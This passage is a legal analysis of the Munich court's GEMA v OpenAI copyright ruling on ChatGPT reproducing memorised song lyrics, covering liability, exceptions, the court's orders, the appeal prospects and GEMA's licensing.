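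OpenAI's inability to predict an answer is a more serious problem for a test based on control. The court replied that OpenAI had known about memorisation since at least 2021. The company had confirmed to Carlini's team that the passages they extracted came from GPT-2's training data, and Nasr's team told it in 2023, before publication, about texts recovered from GPT-3.5 Turbo. This shows that OpenAI knew of the general risk, but not that it knew ChatGPT would output these nine lyrics. The court used this knowledge to show that OpenAI would be liable for communication even as an intermediary. Its main reasoning treats OpenAI as the direct infringer and does not depend on that knowledge.

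### Between a simple prompt and a provoked answer

The court accepted that a user could take control of the copying away from OpenAI by provoking an answer. It did not define provocation, since it considered GEMA's prompts too simple to qualify. Provoking an answer could mean supplying its content, as OpenAI's lawyers did with their riddle, or it could mean pushing the chatbot into something it would normally refuse to do. The two meanings lead to different results in the cases in between:

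| What the user does | Where the words come from | Likely result under the court's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a song's lyrics by title | The model | OpenAI is responsible, as the court held |
| Asks a custom agent with the role of a lyrics expert | The model | OpenAI is responsible; the prohibition covers such answers |
| Repeats a simple question until the lyrics appear | The model | Probably OpenAI |
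| Types half a verse and asks for the rest | The user, then the model | Probably OpenAI for the second half |
| Uses a trick to get round a refusal | The model | Unclear |
| Pastes in a whole lyric and asks for it back | The user | Probably the user |

The custom agents are the most important of these cases for the appeal, because all of GEMA's evidence on GPT-4o came from them. GEMA's lawyers gave the agents the role of a lyrics expert in order to get lyrics, but did not supply any lyrics themselves. OpenAI sells custom agents as a feature, so it is awkward for the company to say that a customer who assigns one a role has forced the model to behave in unintended ways.

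The Regional Court did not discuss the agents when it assigned responsibility for the answers. To look more closely, an appeal court would have to sort the answers by model, which the Regional Court did not do. Even if the appeal court held the lawyers responsible for what the agents wrote, the answers from GPT-4 would still be at issue, because OpenAI's objection about the lyrics expert does not apply to them.

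The hardest case is a user who tricks ChatGPT into reproducing lyrics after it has refused. Under the court's reasoning, OpenAI is responsible because the lyrics still come from its training data. But OpenAI tried to prevent the copying, and the user deliberately got around the refusal. A court could hold both responsible, because the rules of criminal law allow for more than one perpetrator. The user's responsibility might then reduce OpenAI's blame without removing it.

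### Quotation, pastiche and private copying

OpenAI defended the answers under the exceptions for quotation, pastiche and private copying. The court also ruled out the text and data mining exception because OpenAI had not explained how showing a lyric to a user could serve data analysis and because, in any case, the exception does not cover making works available.

The quotation exception in section 51 requires a purpose, such as illustrating a statement or defending an opinion. The court held that a model cannot engage intellectually with a work and so cannot pursue such a purpose. It also rejected the pastiche exception in section 51a, because a pastiche requires artistic engagement with an existing work and a model has no personality to express. The court added that GEMA's prompts had no artistic content.

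This reasoning is inconsistent because the court treats OpenAI as the one who copies the lyrics but looks for the purpose of the copying in the model. An essayist who uses ChatGPT to help interpret two lines of "Über den Wolken" may well have a purpose that the law recognises, whatever the model is capable of. The result is still right for GEMA's prompts, since a bare request for lyrics involves neither commentary nor art.

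The private copying exception in section 53 depends on who makes the copy. It benefits only natural persons, and the defendants are companies. The court added that the reasons for exempting private use cannot justify copying on OpenAI's scale. If the Higher Regional Court decided that users make the copies, many of them could probably rely on this exception, although businesses could not. OpenAI would then have defeated most of the copying claim, and GEMA would have to rely on its claims about public access.

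### Altered lyrics under a songwriter's name

GEMA also wanted to stop ChatGPT from crediting the altered texts to the songwriters. For "36 Grad" and "Junge", this claim failed on the facts because ChatGPT had named the performing bands, 2raumwohnung and Die Ärzte, and not the lyricists.

For the other seven songs, the court held that the general right of personality protects authors against the attribution of works that are not theirs. It cited a 1989 judgment about pictures falsely attributed to the painter Emil Nolde. GEMA lost this claim because ChatGPT's answers were altered versions of the writers' own lyrics, and the originals were still recognisable. GEMA won on copyright for the same reason.

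The court also found that the false credits affected only the writers' professional lives, where the right of personality protects them only against serious harm such as stigmatisation or social exclusion. Section 14 separately protects a work against distortion. The court left open whether the answers violated it, because OpenAI may not use them anyway. For the same reason, it rejected GEMA's alternative claim under section 13, which concerns how authors are named. A right merely to have one's name removed is useful to a writer who must tolerate an adaptation or wants to allow it.

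An entirely invented song under Herbert Grönemeyer's name might contain none of his lyrics and so not infringe copyright, but it would be closer to the Nolde case than any of the answers in evidence.

### Filters and web search

The law firm Osborne Clarke advises AI companies to filter both prompts and answers, especially for short works such as lyrics and poems. ChatGPT appears to have become stricter since GEMA's test. The critic writing for Wolters Kluwer found that it no longer gave out the nine lyrics and would not even translate the passages of the judgment that quote them. This suggests that blocking famous lyrics is feasible but can interfere with legitimate requests.

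An effective filter would prevent further infringement through answers, because ChatGPT would produce no new copies and ordinary users could no longer call up the lyrics. It would also affect which prompts count as simple and which as provoked. If ChatGPT refuses plain questions, anyone who still obtains a lyric has probably made a deliberate effort to do so, and OpenAI can more plausibly argue that the user is responsible. But a filter that recognises only exact text would be inadequate, because the prohibition also covers altered versions and parts of the lyrics.

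GEMA had excluded web search to show that the lyrics came from the model. With web search, a chatbot can display lyrics it finds online without having memorised them. The lyrics would be just as recognisable and would end up in the same chat history. OpenAI's comparison with search engines would then be more plausible, because the words would come from someone else's website, though OpenAI's software would still fetch them and put them into the answer.

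Szpunar's opinion in Like Company v Google deals with this kind of answer. According to the press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, he proposes that whether an answer reproduces a press article should depend on two factors:

- whether the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, for example by circumventing a paywall
- whether the answer only reports facts or reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original

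He would normally find that the chatbot makes articles available to the public if their wording is systematically recognisable in its answers.

Bonadio argues that short paraphrases based on a web search fall outside the press publishers' right. Neither this argument nor Szpunar's distinction between facts and wording helps OpenAI much with lyrics, because a user who asks for a chorus wants the exact words. Some of Szpunar's other criteria might help OpenAI if courts applied them to songwriters. Four lines of "Männer" do not replace the full lyrics, and a few screenshots are weak evidence that an answer is systematically recognisable. But Szpunar was interpreting a right that protects publishers' investment, so a lower threshold may apply to authors.

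His proposal on responsibility could matter more. He would hold the provider responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken adequate measures to counter them credibly and effectively. The Regional Court did not allow such a defence, because it treated OpenAI as a direct infringer. OpenAI had told the court that many of its measures were meant to stop its models from repeating training text. ChatGPT still answered GEMA's plain questions with most of the text of five songs, so the measures would probably not excuse the answers in this case. They might protect OpenAI in a future case about a version of ChatGPT that reliably refuses such requests.

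## What the orders require and what the appeal court can change

The Regional Court's orders on disclosure and damages cover both the models and ChatGPT's answers. If the Higher Regional Court lifted only the prohibition on copies in the models, OpenAI would still owe GEMA information and compensation for the answers. LG München I made these orders:

| Subject | What the court ordered | Security for early enforcement |
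|---|---|---|
| Models | OpenAI must not copy the nine lyrics, in whole or in part, in language models | €200,000 |
| Answers | OpenAI must not copy the lyrics or make them available through a chatbot, even in part or in altered form | €200,000 |
| Disclosure | OpenAI must report the number and extent of the infringements and its revenue, from 30 November 2022 for the American company and 14 December 2023 for the Irish one | €40,000 |
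| Damages | OpenAI must compensate GEMA for past and future loss, in an amount still to be calculated | None |
| Publication | GEMA may announce the result in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* at OpenAI's expense, within six weeks of the ruling becoming final | €20,000 |
| Warning letter | OpenAI must pay €4,620.70 in lawyers' fees, plus interest | 110% of the sum |
| Costs of the case | OpenAI pays 80% and GEMA 20% | 110% of the sum |

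The court can fine OpenAI up to €250,000 for each breach of a prohibition. The money would go to the state, not to GEMA. If the court could not collect a fine, it could order the detention of a responsible director instead.

The split of costs reflects GEMA's defeat on personality rights. For the same reason, the court accepted only €480,000, or 80%, of the €600,000 claim value on which GEMA had based its bill for the warning letter.

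Nobody yet knows what the damages will be. Section 97 of the German Copyright Act lets a rightsholder base them on its own loss, the infringer's profit or a reasonable licence fee. OpenAI's profit from nine lyrics is hard to isolate, since subscribers pay for the whole service. If one answer in a million contained one of the songs, and a court divided revenue of €1 billion equally among all answers, the songs' share would be €1,000. A licence fee would probably give GEMA more, but the parties would have to argue about what is reasonable. Klos (2025) expects the commercial impact on OpenAI to be manageable.

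### Enforcement before the appeal is decided

GEMA can enforce most of the orders before the appeal court decides, but it must first provide the security listed in the table, usually as a bank guarantee. The security protects OpenAI if it wins on appeal.

OpenAI wanted the court to set a much higher sum, based on its revenue in Germany. It argued that the prohibition would force it to shut down the models until the appeal hearing, which it expected in about 18 months (around May 2027, if counted from the ruling). The court replied that, by OpenAI's own estimate, the company could train a new model in six months, so it could not claim losses for longer than that. The court also found the figures too vague. OpenAI had given a flat percentage of its gross margin on subscriptions without explaining whether it had deducted the costs it would save, and it had offered no evidence.

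There is no public sign that GEMA has provided security or that a court has fined OpenAI. GEMA has good reason to wait, because under section 717 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, a party that enforces a judgment early must compensate the other side if a higher court overturns it, regardless of fault. The security does not cap this liability, so if OpenAI switched off ChatGPT in Germany because of the prohibition and then won its appeal, GEMA could owe far more than €200,000, although OpenAI would have to show that it had kept its losses down.

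The disclosure order carries less risk for GEMA because compiling a report costs OpenAI much less than closing a service. But GEMA would keep what it learned about OpenAI's revenue even if OpenAI later won, so OpenAI could ask the Higher Regional Court to suspend enforcement until it decides the appeal.

### Withdrawing ChatGPT, retraining or taking a licence

OpenAI told the Regional Court that it might have to withdraw ChatGPT from Germany if the prohibition was too vague. It argued that this would be disproportionate, because the lyrics are a tiny part of what people use the service for, while a shutdown would harm education, research and the economy. It added that anyone can already read the lyrics online for free.

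The court did not decide whether a copyright injunction can be refused as disproportionate. The German Patent Act has expressly allowed this for patent injunctions since 2021, but the Copyright Act expressly allows it only for related claims, such as the destruction of infringing copies. Either way, the court held, OpenAI had not shown exceptional hardship, because the public could still use similar models from other companies and OpenAI could avoid the prohibition by taking a licence. The court also rejected OpenAI's argument about free lyrics websites, because one person's unlicensed use does not entitle another to do the same.

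OpenAI's warning is hard to reconcile with its other statements. It withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany in April 2025, and the service continued with other models. A shutdown would be necessary only if the newer models also contained the lyrics and OpenAI could neither license nor replace them. But according to Klos, OpenAI and GEMA disagreed at the hearing about whether newer versions of the chatbot infringe copyright.

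OpenAI also asked for at least six months to adapt if it lost. The court refused because OpenAI had known about the alleged infringements for over a year, since GEMA's letter of 6 November 2024, and could have trained a new model in that time. German law places the risk of waiting for a ruling on the defendant. This is harsh on a defendant that disputes the claim, since it would have had to spend a large sum on complying before any court had ruled against it.

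Retraining is a realistic remedy for nine songs because a developer can search its data for the known lyrics, though it may miss altered or incomplete copies. Retraining would be far harder to apply to every protected work a model might memorise, and the court did not address that problem in its reasoning on proportionality.

The law firm Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that developers combine several measures, including internal rules, output filters, licences and retraining. Filters can help OpenAI comply with the prohibition covering ChatGPT's answers, but they would not satisfy the one covering the models, because they leave the weights unchanged.

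### Negligence while the law was unsettled

Section 100 of the German Copyright Act lets an infringer that acted neither intentionally nor negligently pay compensation instead of being subject to an injunction, if obeying the injunction would cause it disproportionately great harm. OpenAI invoked this rule, but the court refused to apply it because it found the company at least negligent.

The court dated OpenAI's knowledge of memorisation to 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the finding covers the whole period for which GEMA claims damages.

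OpenAI replied that it had made an excusable mistake about the law. The court agreed that the highest courts had not yet settled how far the reproduction right and the text and data mining exception reach. But German courts excuse such a mistake only if the company had no reason to expect that judges might disagree. According to the court, OpenAI did not argue this or say that it had taken legal advice.

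Under this standard, a company that acts while the law is unclear does so at its own risk. This follows German copyright law's strict approach, and OpenAI is unlikely to overturn the negligence finding merely by showing that experts disagree. It would have a better chance of avoiding damages by persuading the appeal court that there was no infringement. Even without negligence, GEMA could still claim for unjust enrichment, which courts often measure by the licence fee the infringer saved.

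### Whether the prohibition covers newer models

The prohibition probably covers more models than GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the only ones in which the court found the lyrics, although Klos reports that the ruling applies only to those two. It forbids OpenAI to copy the lyrics in "language models" and gives copying in those two models as examples. German courts extend an injunction to later acts that are essentially the same as the one they prohibited, so a newer model that had memorised "Atemlos" in the same way would very likely be covered.

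OpenAI objected that such wording left it unclear what the court was prohibiting, especially when lyrics appear only in part or in altered form. The judges thought OpenAI could work this out from the examples in evidence. Without such wording, they reasoned, GEMA would have to bring a new lawsuit every time a chatbot changed a few words.

The prohibition does not cover other songs, however similar the facts. GEMA would also have to prove a breach before the Regional Court could fine OpenAI. If a newer version of ChatGPT does not output lyrics, GEMA cannot repeat its original experiment, and without OpenAI's help it could find it very hard to prove that the weights contain an infringing copy.

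The order on the models may also apply only in Germany, so OpenAI could try to avoid it by moving the weights to servers abroad. The order on ChatGPT's answers would still apply as long as people in Germany could obtain the lyrics. GEMA could also sue in the country where the new servers were located, and if that country were in the EU, the same 2001 directive would apply.

### What the Higher Regional Court can review

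Under the German Code of Civil Procedure, the losing party has one month after receiving the full judgment to file notice of appeal and two months to file the written grounds. The court can extend the deadline for the grounds by up to a month without the other side's consent, or for longer if the other side agrees. OpenAI filed its notice in early December 2025. If it filed its grounds only in April 2026, as some dates in circulation might suggest, GEMA must have agreed to an extension.

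The Higher Regional Court reviews the law afresh, so it can adopt another definition of reproduction or read the exceptions differently. But under section 529, it must accept the first court's findings of fact unless there are concrete reasons to doubt that they are correct or complete. A contradiction in the judgment, or evidence that the first court ignored, could be such a reason. OpenAI cannot meet this standard just by offering another possible interpretation of the same screenshots.

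Section 531 also restricts new evidence, so a party usually cannot hold back material at first instance and produce it on appeal. This could prevent OpenAI from submitting measurements of how likely GPT-4 was to return each lyric, since the company could have made them in 2025.

But the section has an exception for points that the first court considered irrelevant. The Regional Court held that exactly how a model memorises a text did not matter. If the appeal judges think it does, OpenAI may be able to submit evidence about the models' internal workings, and GEMA could respond with its own. The appeal court might then appoint an expert, which would take time but would give it a firmer factual basis than the first court had.

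The appeal court normally decides the case itself and sends it back to the lower court only in exceptional cases. It can reject a hopeless appeal without a hearing if the judges are unanimous and the case has no fundamental importance, but that seems very unlikely here. OpenAI's own appeal cannot leave the company worse off. To revive the personality claims it lost, GEMA would have to file either its own appeal or a cross-appeal, with the cross-appeal due by the deadline for its reply. A cross-appeal would lapse if OpenAI withdrew its appeal.

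A further appeal would go to the Federal Court of Justice, which decides only questions of law and generally accepts the facts as the appeal court found them. The Higher Regional Court can allow this appeal if the case is of fundamental importance, would help to develop the law or is needed to keep German case law consistent. If it refuses, the losing party can ask the Federal Court of Justice to take the case anyway, provided the amount at stake exceeds a threshold, which the claims here easily do.

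### Why the winner wanted a ruling from Luxembourg

In June 2025, GEMA asked the Regional Court to pause the case and refer it to the EU Court of Justice. Klos reports that both parties wanted a referral, although the judgment records only GEMA's request. OpenAI also called for "clarity at European level" after it lost.

GEMA asked for a referral to the EU Court five months before it knew it would win. It was worried about *Like Company v Google*, already before the EU Court, because it thought the Hungarian judges who referred that case had described the technology imprecisely. A referral from Munich would have given the EU Court a better-documented case in which a model had returned protected texts.

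The Regional Court refused for three reasons. It said that existing EU case law left it in no doubt about reproduction and making available, and that the text and data mining exception clearly did not apply. It also trusted the EU Court to understand the central copyright problem in the Hungarian case despite any weaknesses in the description.

As a court of first instance, the Munich court was free not to refer questions to the EU Court, but its reasoning is not entirely convincing. When it found OpenAI negligent, it acknowledged that the highest courts had not clarified the rules it now considered clear. It could be sure of its own answer, but the lack of agreement was still a good reason to ask. The court also expected the Hungarian case to settle the point. That will not happen if the EU Court follows Advocate General Szpunar, who has since advised it not to answer the questions about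 training.

In the Suno case, it was the defendant that asked for a referral. LG München I (2026) refused again, on much the same grounds.

Under Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Higher Regional Court may refer a question to the EU Court if it needs the answer to decide the case. It does not normally have to, because the loser can still turn to the Federal Court of Justice. As the last court in the system, the Federal Court of Justice must refer any question of EU law that is necessary for its decision, unless the EU Court has already answered it or the answer is obvious. The answer would have to be equally obvious to courts in other member states. That standard is difficult to meet while courts in London and Munich describe models so differently, even though English courts are no longer part of the EU system.

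This makes a referral more likely as the case goes further. A referral would also delay the result considerably. The Hungarian questions reached the EU Court in April 2025, and it does not appear to have answered them by early December 2026.

### Possible outcomes of the appeal

| Outcome | Effect on GEMA | Effect on OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling upheld | Keeps both prohibitions and can seek licence fees for the models as well as the answers | Must keep the nine lyrics out of its models in Germany or license them; faces a greater risk of similar claims |
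| Upheld only for answers | Receives damages for the answers but loses its main argument for licensing the models | Can comply with effective filters and need not retrain |
| Reversed | Loses its orders, must bear the costs and is liable for losses from any early enforcement | Owes GEMA nothing in this case, subject to a further appeal |
| Proceedings stayed for the EU Court | Keeps a judgment that it can enforce at its own risk | Gains time, but damages may grow if infringements continue |

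A split result would probably suit OpenAI nearly as well as a complete win. The company would still pay something for the nine lyrics, but it would be rid of the finding that threatens its models. GEMA would be left with claims that depend on proving that a chatbot had reproduced lyrics in its output. As filters improve, those claims would become rarer and less valuable.

OpenAI would win completely only if the appeal judges also rejected the findings on ChatGPT's answers, or held that users alone are responsible for those answers. GEMA would then almost certainly try to take the case further.

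A ruling for GEMA would bind only the parties. German courts do not have to follow another court's decision in a different case, so a publisher or author with a similar claim would still have to prove it. But judges take appeal rulings seriously, especially those from the Federal Court of Justice, and companies often settle once the law looks clear.

The parties could also settle before the appeal court rules, and how they settle would matter to others. If OpenAI withdrew its appeal, the Regional Court's judgment would become final, except for any part GEMA had appealed. If GEMA instead withdrew its lawsuit with OpenAI's consent, the judgment would lose its legal effect, though lawyers could still cite its reasoning. OpenAI would therefore have an incentive to pay more for a settlement in which GEMA withdraws the lawsuit.

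### GEMA's licence for AI companies

GEMA presented a licence model for generative AI in September 2024, two months before it sued OpenAI. The headline rate is 30% of a provider's net income. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that GEMA wants fees for training, for outputs and for what users later do with them, such as putting them online.

OpenAI called GEMA's licensing model unreasonable and accused GEMA of suing only to impose it. GEMA answered that the model covers complete songs, not the separate lyrics in this case, and the court noted that GEMA had not offered OpenAI a specific licence. This weakens OpenAI's accusation, but it also weakens the court's assurance that OpenAI could avoid the prohibition by taking a licence, because no ready-made licence was available.

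The 30% rate makes more sense for a music generator, whose whole income comes from music, than for a general chatbot. When GEMA announced the lawsuit, it put OpenAI's annual revenue at more than two billion dollars. Thirty per cent of that would be over 600 million dollars a year, which would be hard to justify for nine lyrics. A licence for ChatGPT would need a different basis, perhaps a fixed sum for GEMA's repertoire or a share of revenue based on how often users ask for lyrics.

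The German Collecting Societies Act obliges GEMA to license its rights on reasonable terms to anyone who asks. If GEMA and a user disagree only about the price, section 37 of the Act lets the user pay the amount it accepts and either deposit the rest of what GEMA demands or pay it under reservation. The licence then counts as granted while they argue about the fee. OpenAI could try this route to remove the threat of an injunction, at least for future use, though it would first have to establish which rights it needs and what GEMA is asking for them.

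In the Suno case, the Regional Court said that a later payment does not fully replace a licence, because a licence usually also settles how long, where and in what way the user may use a work. The court was applying American law on injunctions at that point, but its reasoning applies equally to the dispute with OpenAI. The court also held that GEMA's willingness to license did not make its request for a prohibition unfair.

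Neither GEMA nor OpenAI appears to have announced licence talks with the other. Klos thinks OpenAI would probably have to accept a GEMA licence if the ruling is upheld.

### The dispute between GEMA and YouTube

GEMA previously had a long dispute with YouTube, which belongs to Google. Their licence agreement expired in 2009, and talks about a new one broke down. At the end of March that year, YouTube began blocking many music videos in Germany. Google said GEMA wanted 12 cents for each video streamed, while a GEMA spokeswoman said it had proposed one cent.

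Estimates of how much was blocked varied widely. A study sponsored by the rival video site MyVideo found that Germans could not watch 61.5% of the 1,000 most popular clips. Another study estimated that about 3% of all videos were blocked, and 10% of those with more than a million views.

Neither GEMA nor YouTube won completely in court. Google partly lost a case in 2012 over how much it had to do to keep infringing videos off YouTube. In June 2015 a Munich court rejected GEMA's claim for €1.6 million in damages, and a higher court did the same. GEMA and YouTube settled on 31 October 2016, after more than seven years. YouTube agreed to pay for views of GEMA's music, but the two sides kept the amount secret.

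The blocking also hurt some of the people GEMA represents. The economists Tobias Kretschmer and Christian Peukert estimated in 2020 that it had reduced sales of recorded music in Germany by about 5% to 10% and had hurt newcomers more than established artists. GEMA therefore had a strong commercial reason to reach an agreement with YouTube.

GEMA has less reason to fear losing access to ChatGPT than it had with YouTube. Songwriters do not depend on a chatbot to find an audience the way many musicians depended on YouTube, and OpenAI would lose far more than GEMA's members if it closed its German service over nine lyrics. But OpenAI can block lyrics and keep almost everything its customers pay for, an option YouTube lacked because it could not run a music video service without music. If the appeal court upholds only the prohibition on answers, OpenAI may decide that it does not need GEMA's licence.
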